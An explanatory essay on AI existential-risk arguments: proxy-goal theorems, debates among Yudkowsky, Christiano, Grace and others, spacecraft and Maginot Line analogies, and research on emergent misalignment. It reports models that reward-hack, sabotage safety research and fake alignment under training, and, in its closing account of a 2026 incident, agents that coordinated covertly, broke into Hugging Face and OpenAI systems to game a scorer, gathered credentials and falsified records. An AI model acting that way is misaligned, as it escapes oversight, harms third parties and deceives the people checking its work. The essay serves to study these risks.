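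He adds that only some omissions would do this. Torres's comparison with a telephone number, where dialing one wrong digit always reaches the wrong person, is therefore a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. The essay is also about whether the future would be worth anything, which is separate from whether anyone would survive.

### The omission theorem

A proxy goal is a measurable stand-in that an AI optimises in place of what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when an incomplete proxy goal does harm.

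In their model, the world is a list of numbers, one for each thing people care about. People want more of everything, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one thing means less of another. A robot receives a goal that includes only some of the numbers, and it keeps changing the world until its score on that goal is as high as the resources allow.

If the world settles into a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If some omitted thing were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources for something the goal does mention, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

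This need not be a disaster, because the omitted thing may matter little or have a minimum that people can live with. The main theorem says when it is one. Let U(s) be how much people value a state of the world s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the available resources are enough to produce it. The theorem requires that, for every level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually makes it either impossible or worse than u. When this condition holds, pursuing any incomplete goal far enough leads to an outcome as bad as one cares to name, provided that the omitted thing can fall low enough. When it fails, the theorem no longer guarantees this for every incomplete goal, though an incomplete goal may still do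 harm.

### The same mistake with more power

Suppose people care about two things, a and b, which have to share ten units of resources, so a + b = 10. They value the result at ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, halving either quantity lowers the value by 0.69, however much of it there was. An AI has instructions to raise a, and its goal doesn't mention b. Before it starts, a is 2 and b is 8.

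| How far the AI gets | a | b | Value if people want ln a + ln b | Value if people want a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 10 |
| Ideal split | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
| Weak optimiser | 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 10 |
| Stronger optimiser | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 10 |
| Strong optimiser | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 10 |
| Even stronger optimiser | 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 | 10 |

The goal is equally wrong in every row. The weak optimiser leaves people better off than they were at the start, and close to the ideal, so anyone who tested it would probably be pleased. The strong optimiser does enormous damage. Between the last two rows, the AI cuts b to a hundredth of its previous value to raise a by only 0.1 per cent.

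Soares makes the same point about real systems on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says that an AI that does mostly what people want while it is weak may be doing something slightly different, and that difference can become large once the AI is smarter. MIRI likewise argues that many goals are safe for a weak AI to pursue but dangerous for a strong one to pursue to the limit.

The last column shows what would happen if people valued a + b, as they might with two brands of bottle. They could replace every lost unit of b with a unit of a, so the omission would do no harm at any level of power. Greater power therefore makes an omission decisive only when nothing else can make up for what is missing. Air is an example, because no quantity of bottles makes up for a lack of it.

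The damage also depends on the AI continuing to raise a. If it were instructed to raise a to 6 and stop, the value would end at 3.18 no matter how powerful the AI was. A crude safeguard can also prevent most of the damage. A rule that b must never fall below 1, which is far from the ideal of 5, would keep the value at 2.20 or above, but somebody would have to know that b matters to write that rule.

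### How bad the omission has to be

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the theorem's condition is the wrong one. His first objection is that the theorem shows harm would occur only if the omitted thing could fall far enough, and it might not be able to. A referee for the NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper containing the theorem in 2020, similarly wrote that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists.

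In Neth's example, people care about happiness and beauty and value their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and each further unit takes twice the resources of the one before. An AI that maximises happiness alone always ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, people are worse off, because their total has dropped from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, their total has risen from 4 to about 4.25, so they are slightly better off even without beauty.

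Neth also objects that the condition excludes any set of values with a limit on how bad things can get. Many people would find such a limit reasonable, and proxy goals can obviously do harm even if there is one.

He suggests a simpler condition, which is that some omitted thing is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Breathable air easily meets this condition. When the condition holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. This version suits the argument about extinction better, because the number of living people has a minimum of zero and the condition doesn't require assuming that anything infinitely bad could happen.

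But the model also assumes that the AI controls everything on the list, which is a version of the matter premise. It further assumes that reducing an omitted thing always frees something the AI can use, which is doubtful for many things people value. An AI that wanted more computers could use people's land and electricity, but it would gain little by making everyone forget how to play the piano. So the omissions most likely to be fatal involve the physical resources that people live on.

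### Whether an AI would push that far

Neither theorem covers how long the damage would take, and both assume an AI that pursues its goal to the limit. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, doubts that companies would build many systems like that. She describes a possible future in which one AI tries to make Walmart profitable and another directs traffic. Both make plans and forecasts, but neither tries to take over the world to achieve its goal, because they aren't built to seize every opportunity. If extreme optimisers cause trouble whenever a user describes a goal slightly wrongly, customers have a reason to prefer milder systems.

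She adds that acquiring vast resources is worthwhile only for a goal that reaches far into the future. Someone who only wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess research.

MIRI replies that being able to finish long, difficult projects is nearly the same thing as persistently pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops playing to win. This is a good argument that useful AI will be persistent within a task, but a weaker one that the task will have no end, since even Stockfish stops when the game is over.

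### Changing the goal along the way

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot leave everything its goal doesn't mention exactly as it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people. But nobody has a complete list of the things to leave alone, and an AI that does anything large will change many of them.

The other remedy is to let people revise the goal as they go. In the example with a and b, another unit of a is worth more than another unit of b as long as a is below 5. Telling the AI to raise a is therefore good at the start, even though it leaves out half of what people value. Once a passes 5, people should tell the AI to raise b instead. This way, a series of incomplete goals can lead to nearly the ideal result.

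This works only if the robot doesn't destroy things for no benefit to its goal, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and lets them change its instructions. Without the first condition, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch the robot off immediately. People could in theory reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies.

Neth points out that the full method requires people to measure everything they care about, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. He considers a more modest rule of stopping whenever things start getting worse. But people may not notice the decline or may blame the wrong cause, and the harm may come late.

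The theorem and Wiener's warning therefore both imply that an incomplete goal becomes decisive when a powerful system pursues it faster than people can correct it. The mathematics supports the goal premise only if the no-repair premise also holds, and it can't establish whether people would find the fault in time or be able to repair it.

### Learning values the way AI learned faces

Developers now train models on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing down a list of values. Grace argues that this changes the kind of mistake to expect. A person who lists human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. But AI image generators learned from photographs, and the faces they produce almost never lack a nose. She once saw a generated face that was neon green goo, but she thinks developers could make such failures very rare.

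On this view, an AI might learn human values with small errors in all of them instead of missing one entirely. People's values also differ, so "human values" covers a range, and being ruled by an AI within that range might be no worse than being ruled by a stranger. Grace says she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

The example with a and b supports her. Suppose the AI's goal includes both things but weights them 60 to 40 instead of equally:

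goal = 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b

Even an infinitely powerful optimiser would stop at a = 6 and b = 4, because going further would lower its own score. People would get 3.18, very close to the ideal 3.22. With weights of 90 to 10, they would still get 2.20. The damage from a wrong weight stays limited however powerful the AI is, unlike the damage from a missing value, which grows without limit. As Grace points out, Yudkowsky's examples all involve a missing value.

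Her comparison with faces has a weakness, though. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, which may be very unlike the training examples. Neth cites a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues tested this. They trained a scoring model to imitate the judgements of a larger model, which stood in for people, and then optimised a language model's answers for high scores. The larger model's ratings of the answers rose at first and then fell, although the scores kept rising. Scoring models trained on more data gave better results, which is partly what Grace would predict.

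Grace herself describes a worse possibility, in which an AI understands that it is in training and pretends to have the intended values. Its real goal could then be almost anything, however good the training examples were. MIRI worries mainly that developers can't give an AI a chosen goal at all, and argues that they are too far from being able to do so for a badly specified goal to be what kills them. If MIRI is right, neither the omission theorem nor Grace's reply describes the main danger.

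*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between them. It suggests that AIs with quite alien motivations might still behave reliably enough outside their training, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such AIs to turn down chances to gain power once they are smarter than people.

### A trillionth of the resources

Humans might survive an AI whose goal captured much less than all of human values. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". By his standard, an AI that ruined most of the future but spared one village would count as a success.

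Paul Christiano argues that a very slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to keep humanity alive. Humans are far from perfectly kind, but he thinks that together they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures. An AI with access to the whole solar system could keep humanity alive with a much smaller share. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that is nearly 20 times as much power as humanity uses. Leaving the Earth all of its sunlight would take about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* concludes that when survival requires so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against it would outweigh the gain from taking people's resources.

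Christiano sees no good reason to expect AI to have a million times less kindness than the one intelligent species we know. Developers train models to imitate people and to treat them well, whereas evolution was not aimed at producing kindness. Yudkowsky answers that human kindness resulted from many historical accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano replies that a long list of accidents makes kindness look less rare, because other minds will have accidents of their own. He is persuaded by one counterargument, that evolution had little time to act on humans after they became intelligent, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. On this argument, long training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it.

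Soares accepts that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way would give them a decent chance of a good future, but he doubts that an AI would spend the resources that way. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful wishers survived. Or it might care about something close to human welfare and find a better use for the same resources. Similarly, he thinks that people who met a young alien species would rather teach the aliens about friendship than simply give them what they asked for. Soares isn't sure that he is more than 90 per cent confident in this.

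Slight concern for people protects them only if the AI would rather provide a little for them than get a little more of what it already has in enormous quantities, and the disagreement depends on whether it would. With the numbers from the earlier example, an AI with the goal 0.999999 ln a + 0.000001 ln b would leave b a millionth of the resources. With the goal 0.999999a + 0.000001b, it would leave b nothing, because each unit of resources adds more to its score when it goes to a.

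A trillionth of the Sun's output would be plenty to sustain humanity, but an AI in the middle of a takeover wouldn't have the Sun's output yet, and might kill people to win the conflict. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would almost certainly die.

### One bad lesson that spread

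Grace's argument works best if small errors in training lead to small errors in the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a counterexample in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and didn't warn the user.

The retrained model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes answered open-ended questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by giving dangerous advice. On a chosen set of questions, it gave answers like these about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the assistant's apparent dishonesty in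 the original examples.

This is good evidence that one narrow fault in training can affect a model's behaviour widely, but much weaker evidence that such a fault would lead to extinction. The model still answered most questions normally, and it didn't pursue any single goal. Yudkowsky himself thought the result might be good news, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked. If so, training that strengthens one might strengthen the rest.

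Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for that idea later in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they identified a pattern of activity inside the model that also appeared when it processed the words of morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the damage.

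In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers showed that the problem could arise from a proxy goal. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests on which cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help with a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

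This model was harder to repair. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on longer tasks by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread, apparently because cheating no longer implied that it was a bad character. The researchers could try one remedy after another because they knew what they had done to the model and because it was too weak to stop them.

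## Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Webb telescope

Engineers lose most chances to repair a spacecraft once it launches, because nobody can reach a probe in deep space. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) uses two lost Mars probes to explain why he thinks humanity has only one chance to get artificial superintelligence (ASI) right. The James Webb Space Telescope is a good test of his comparison because hundreds of its parts each had to work the first time, and they did.

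### How an update cut off Viking 1

The Viking 1 lander reached the surface of Mars in July 1976 for a mission that NASA expected to last 90 days. Six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data. By then, Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, NASA had switched off the two orbiters that once relayed the lander's data. One of the lander's two radio receivers had also failed, and the other worked only through a steerable antenna. All contact therefore depended on a program that kept this antenna pointing at Earth.

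The lander's batteries were also wearing out. To make them last longer, engineers sent instructions on November 19, 1982, to discharge them to a set voltage instead of for a fixed time. The instructions overwrote the antenna's pointing data in the computer's memory, so the antenna then pointed at Earth only by chance.

Controllers first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped, and took about a week to find the real fault. They then worked out where the wrong numbers would point the antenna and transmitted commands at high power, hoping the antenna would pick up a strong signal from the side. Some attempts failed because the transmitter kept cutting out, and three sets of commands were useless because they lacked a required opening sequence. NASA ended the mission in March 1983.

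Ten months before the fatal update, engineers had prepared for a loss of contact by programming the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received nothing from Earth for about two months. But they designed this backup for a failed receiver, so it used the same antenna and pointing data. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a statement from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, describes a plan to listen for one more automatic transmission that May.

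Yudkowsky argues that being able to send updates to the lander never made it accessible in the way a car on Earth is, just as wings don't make an aeroplane weightless. Updates could help only while the equipment that received them worked. He incorrectly writes that the antenna had been pointing at an orbiter, but this doesn't weaken his argument. A working orbiter would have given engineers another way to receive data from the lander.

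### Eleven months of hidden leakage

Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992, carried a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite when they meet. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), oxidizer probably seeped through valves into the surrounding tubing during the eleven-month flight. On August 21, 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit, the probe began to pressurise its tanks. This probably forced the oxidizer into contact with the fuel, and the reaction burst the tubing. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, the escaping gas and fuel would have set the probe spinning, which would have triggered an emergency mode that cancelled the remaining commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on.

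NASA had turned the transmitter off for 14 minutes, including warm-up time, because the shock of opening the valves might have damaged it, so the investigators had no data from the moment of failure. They considered about 60 explanations and reached the most probable one by elimination, without finding what they called a "smoking gun".

Radio astronomers in the United States and Britain searched for the probe by listening for a separate beacon on board, which would have shown that the probe was intact. But controllers had already commanded the probe to enter a safe mode, and nobody realised until months later that the beacon could not switch on in that mode.

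The board criticised NASA for relying too heavily on equipment inherited from Earth-orbiting satellites, though it could not link this directly to the loss. It considered the valves between fuel and oxidizer unsuitable for an interplanetary flight. The American Institute of Physics summary *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* notes that NASA originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, which would have left the oxidizer far less time to build up.

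Yudkowsky stresses that NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes, and tested their equipment on the ground. But no test in a vacuum chamber would have fully reproduced eleven months of weightless flight.

### When an error is beyond repair

In both cases the fault stayed hidden until it took effect, the repair depended on something that had failed, and the loss was total. If any one of these conditions is missing, engineers have a chance of saving the mission. Viking 1 survived the failure of one receiver because it had another. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, and nobody noticed until the first pictures came back blurred. But astronauts didn't need a working mirror to reach Hubble, and they fitted correcting optics in 1993.

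Whether a loss is total also depends on who suffers it. NASA never recovered Mars Observer, but in 1996 it launched another orbiter with copies of several of the lost instruments. Yudkowsky agrees that the failure was final only for the people who had staked part of their careers on the mission. Human extinction, by contrast, would leave nobody to build a replacement.

On Viking 1 and Mars Observer, the three conditions occurred together by accident. A misaligned superintelligence might create them on purpose by hiding its goals, taking control of the computers people would use to correct it, and then killing everyone. Not every misaligned system would do this. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that a system scheming for power would leave people only one chance, but one that merely games its rewards or misapplies what it has learned need not cause an existential disaster. Much of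 the disagreement is therefore about how often a failure of alignment would produce a schemer.

### Drift and correction

Another reply to the essay treats the subject as a problem in control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. On this reading, a system is lost when it drifts off course faster than its controllers can correct it. Viking 1's controllers could no longer correct it once the antenna turned away. Mars Observer drifted slowly enough for engineers to act, but they had no instrument that showed the drift.

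A simple formula shows how speed and concealment combine. If a fault doubles in size at regular intervals, then

time to act = doubling time × log₂(fatal size / size at which people notice)

Suppose the fault becomes fatal at 1,000 times the size at which people first notice it. They then have about ten doublings to act, which means ten years if it doubles every year and ten days if it doubles every day. If they notice it only at half its fatal size, they have one doubling left, which reduces their time about as much as if the fault had grown ten times faster.

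This reading makes "only one chance" a matter of degree, and it suggests that earlier detection, slower growth, and a means of correction that the fault cannot disable would help. It also fits the earlier result that an incomplete goal does the most harm when people cannot revise it in time. But it works less well for deception, because a system that behaved perfectly until it was sure of winning would show no drift to measure, and people would have to detect its intentions instead.

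### 344 parts that had to work

The Webb telescope was too big to fit in any rocket unfolded, so engineers folded it for launch. Its sunshield alone is about the size of a tennis court. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, count 344 single points of failure, any one of which would probably have ruined the $10 billion telescope. Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, says in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) that this is about three times as many as in a landing on Mars. Webb is about 1.5 million kilometres away, too far for any repair crew to reach. It launched on December 25, 2021, and completed all 50 of its major unfolding steps within two weeks.

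If n independent parts each work with probability p, the chance that all of them work is pⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance that all 344 work, each needs a reliability of

p = 0.9^(1/344) = 0.9997

or one failure in about 3,300 uses. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal with so many parts:

| Reliability of each part | Chance that all of 100 work | Chance that all of 344 work |
|---|---|---|
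| 99% | 37% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 71% |
| 99.97% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

The 344 included 178 release devices. In each one, an electric current melts a fuse wire, which frees a nut and releases whatever the device is holding. Kalia and colleagues estimate that a device works between 99.94 and 99.96 per cent of the time, depending on its type. The probability that all 178 work would then be 90 to 93 per cent, so these devices alone would use up most of a 10 per cent allowance for failure.

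Webb's success is only weak evidence for such estimates, because it is a single case. If each of the 344 parts had been only 99.8 per cent reliable, the telescope would still have had an even chance of working. But its success does show that a complicated machine can work the first time even when a single fault could ruin it.

### How engineers made Webb reliable

To be 95 per cent confident from tests alone that a part was 99.97 per cent reliable, Webb's engineers would have had to test it almost 10,000 times without a failure. They could calculate much of the reliability instead, because they understood how the parts worked. For the release devices, they simulated how variations in the current and the thickness of the wire would affect the fuse. They also estimated how often workers would make mistakes and how often inspectors would miss them. If a worker makes a mistake one time in 100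 and two independent inspectors each miss one mistake in ten, only one device in 10,000 leaves the factory with a fault.

Webb's engineers could not test the assembled telescope under flight conditions either. *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) explains that the telescope was too large, and that one side would be hot while the other was colder than −218 °C. The engineers tested smaller sections and used the results to check computer models of the whole. According to *The Design, Verification, and Performance of the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Davis and colleagues, 2023), no earlier mission had produced flight data for checking models of such a complex system, so the team generally assumed the worst conditions and left a margin for error.

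Ground tests still revealed faults that the calculations had missed. Dozens of screws came loose when engineers shook the sunshield. A release device failed in 2019, and its supplier redesigned it. Human errors, including using the wrong solvent on the propulsion valves, cost $600 million and delayed the project by 18 months. Before launch, inspectors checked about 600 points on the telescope.

Redundancy can improve reliability even more where there is room for it. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100 uses will both fail only once in 10,000. A machine with 100 such pairs works 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for 100 single parts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both parts of a pair, the figure drops to 90 per cent. Webb's mirrors had backup methods of adjustment, but the folded sunshield had no room for spares.

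The engineers could also monitor the telescope as it unfolded and respond to problems. National Geographic's *Relief as NASA’s most powerful space telescope finishes risky unfolding* reports that they dealt with some small ones, such as motors that ran warmer than expected. Mars Observer's controllers could not monitor the spacecraft during its 14 minutes of silence, and the board that investigated its loss recommended receiving data during every critical event.

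### What would carry over to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would run on hardware that engineers understand about as well as NASA understood Webb, but they know much less about how the system's goals and plans arise from billions of numbers. Yudkowsky thinks this rules out NASA's approach, which starts with a design that should already work for well-understood reasons and then improves it. He writes that an aerospace engineer asked to use the same methods to build a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. He thinks AI developers are even further from understanding what they are building.

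Developers have some advantages over NASA in testing. They can copy a model exactly, run it through millions of simulated situations and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong, whereas NASA built only one Webb. But a superintelligence might recognise that it was being tested, which a rocket cannot do, as a comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out. The commenter imagines a space capsule whose software contains a setting that is always 1 in tests and becomes 0 only when astronauts are aboard. If nobody could read the rest of the software, even 10,000 perfect tests would show only how the capsule behaves when the setting is 1. Tests of a superintelligence that recognised them would likewise show only how it behaves when tested.

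The same commenter suggests that enough redundant layers of monitoring could make an otherwise fatal mistake survivable. However, similar AI systems would share blind spots that a hostile one could exploit, whereas Webb's hardware could not try to evade inspection. But an AI that wanted to help could, unlike a valve, report its own faults. Whether intelligence makes the system safer or more dangerous than a telescope therefore depends on its goals.

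NASA could also postpone the launch whenever it found a problem. Shapiro (2022) reports in *The James Webb telescope had 344 ‘single point failures’ before launch* that about 20,000 people worked on the project over almost two decades. The commenter doubts that an AI company would pause for even a year while its competitors continued.

The commenter also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. If each try had a one-in-three chance of disaster, two independent tries would carry a 56 per cent chance of at least one disaster. For a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten generations safely, each would need to be about 99 per cent safe.

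## The Maginot Line and the AI failures of 2026

The chance of getting through a critical try depends partly on what developers have learned from weaker systems and how well those lessons transfer to stronger ones. If they transfer well, developers can make most of their mistakes while those are still survivable. If not, developers could spend years fixing problems successfully and still be unprepared for the first system that can kill everyone.

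### What France learned from one war

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the Maginot Line as its third example, after the two Mars probes. France began building this chain of forts along its eastern border in 1929. It had lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War, and its generals had seen how badly attacks on well-defended positions went. The forts had air conditioning and underground railways to protect their supplies. Yudkowsky thinks they would easily have defeated the German army of the previous war.

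France built the forts to prevent a quick German victory and give its army time to move. They left a gap at the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills, because French commanders expected an invader to need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. In May 1940, German tanks reached the river Meuse, on the far side, in less than three days. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

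Some lessons of the First World War still applied in 1940. The Germans mostly went around the strongest forts, and nearly all of those were still holding out at the armistice. But the French generals judged how fast an army could move by a war fought mainly on foot, and that error contributed greatly to France's defeat.

Yudkowsky mentions that France ignored war games that pointed to the danger. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German troops reached the Meuse in 60 hours, which is close to what happened. The exercise was inexpensive and France could survive any mistakes made in it, but the high command thought Prételat's assumptions too pessimistic and didn't act on the result.

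Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. A commenter on the essay points out that Germany also had only one try at its plan, and the plan worked.

### Faults that might appear only at high ability

Yudkowsky makes the corresponding claim about AI in several points of *AGI Ruin*. In point 3, he introduces the first critical try and grants that developers can "gather all sorts of information beforehand" from systems too weak to kill anyone.

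He expects that information to fall short because developers have to rely on training they did while the system was still harmless (point 10). The 2026 essay compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion, a test that a thief who thought ahead would pass by returning the ten dollars.

Point 13 is about faults that might never appear under safe conditions. Yudkowsky's example is a system that deliberately looks better behaved than it is. Lacking better information, he supposes that this fault appears about as early as the average one, which would mean that around half of a superintelligence's faults first appear even later. In point 12, he adds that a fault may return after a first repair has suppressed it. According to point 14, some faults may appear only when the system has a real opportunity to act on them, since nobody can observe how it responds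 to a chance to replace its developers until it has one.

Developers could try to produce the later faults early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they foresee the right faults, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work later. Suppose each of these three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The chance of dealing with any one fault is then 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and the chance of dealing with all of ten such faults is only 4 per cent. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance for all ten is 74 per cent. This calculation is harsh, because it treats every miss as fatal and the faults as independent, while one good method might fix several at once. But a modest difference in how well the laboratory work carries over clearly can decide the outcome.

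### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano agrees with the first but rejects the second, because he expects researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error. He is more worried that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so that nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

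His reply to point 13 is that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, people die whatever other faults it hides. If they succeed, they can see those faults and work on them. This is a good answer for faults that deception would hide, but it doesn't help with faults that appear only when there is a real opportunity.

Christiano also doubts that any lesson will have to carry over a large gap in ability, since developers can keep training their systems as ability gradually rises. The 2026 essay compares this view to that of an imaginary French official who isn't worried about Germany because its battalions will cross the border one at a time and France can learn from each. The real invasion was gradual in that sense, but France had no time to redesign its defences between one battalion and the next. A small gain in ability can also make a large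 difference to what a system could get away with.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who was a graduate student in mathematics at the time, objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky's wording played down trial and error on non-critical tries. He thought AI systems might attempt deception before they were any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch and correct it. In the comments on the 2026 essay, he expanded on this, arguing that every level of AI ability carries some risk of irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially lower the risk at the next level. That work includes alignment and control research, stronger defences in the wider world, and safety research done by AI. In his view, its value depends on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

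Suppose there are five dangerous levels, each with a 20 per cent risk. The chance of getting through all five is 33 per cent, and preparation that halves every risk raises it to 59 per cent. If each risk is 90 per cent, the same preparation raises the chance from almost nothing to about 5 per cent. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore agree that preparation would halve each risk and still disagree about whether that is enough.

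The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that a critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they couldn't learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned. The Moon landing and the Webb telescope both worked the first time, which he credits to practice in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The claim that nobody can practise this way with AI is a separate one, he argues, and needs its own defence.

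He also asks whether a first critical try has to happen. If the rest of the world stays strong enough, no single AI may ever be able to take over alone. The danger would then come from several AIs acting together, and he suggests that preventing them from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat more capable than people.

Many comments on Yudkowsky's essay discuss whether these critics misread him. One commenter listed quotations from Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith as misrepresentations. Another compared the exchange to asking whether you will sell enough paintings to pay the rent and being told that you underrate the importance of selling paintings. A third checked the quotations against *AGI Ruin* and found Christiano's summary mildly exaggerated and Marks's accurate. Marks wrote that the essay had not changed his mind, since he already accepted that there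 would be critical tries.

Both sides agree that people can learn something from weaker systems but disagree about how much. The essay's historical cases show that experience can fall short, but they don't show how far short it will fall for AI, and the essay's critics have no measurement either. One comment suggests treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first flight into orbit is very different from anything before it, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule differs only in who is aboard. The first superintelligence could fall anywhere between the two.

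### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI failures of 2026 provide some evidence of how much developers learn from mistakes they survive. The most serious happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these tests. Agents running on the models found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

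OpenAI invited in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

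The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would check how they got the answers. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mostly to find out how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check.

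Much of this was familiar in theory. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat to raise their scores, and Carlsmith had called coordination between AIs neglected. Some agents stopped their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might help the group, as instrumental convergence would predict. But knowing the general type of failure was not enough for OpenAI to prevent it.

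METR also found falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but human investigators read the same transcripts. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but it may have missed others because it had to rely heavily on AI to read the material and its data lacked some of the agents' activity.

The falsified records support Marks's expectation that AI would attempt deception before it was good at it. They also make deception a poor example of a fault that appears only in superintelligence. By the reasoning of point 13, however, many other faults could still appear. A list of the deceptions that people caught also leaves out any that worked.

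### Warnings before July and changes afterwards

OpenAI had an earlier chance to learn. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal system. Security staff blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the system, which also erased the messages. But the leaders of the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. By July 8, the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

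Point 12 describes this danger, a fault that returns after a first repair, but the repair here was shallow. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and rebuilding a computer system did not address this. The May warning also resembles Prételat's map exercise, because somebody had the right information and the organisation didn't use it. Both cases fit Christiano's view that the harder problem is institutional.

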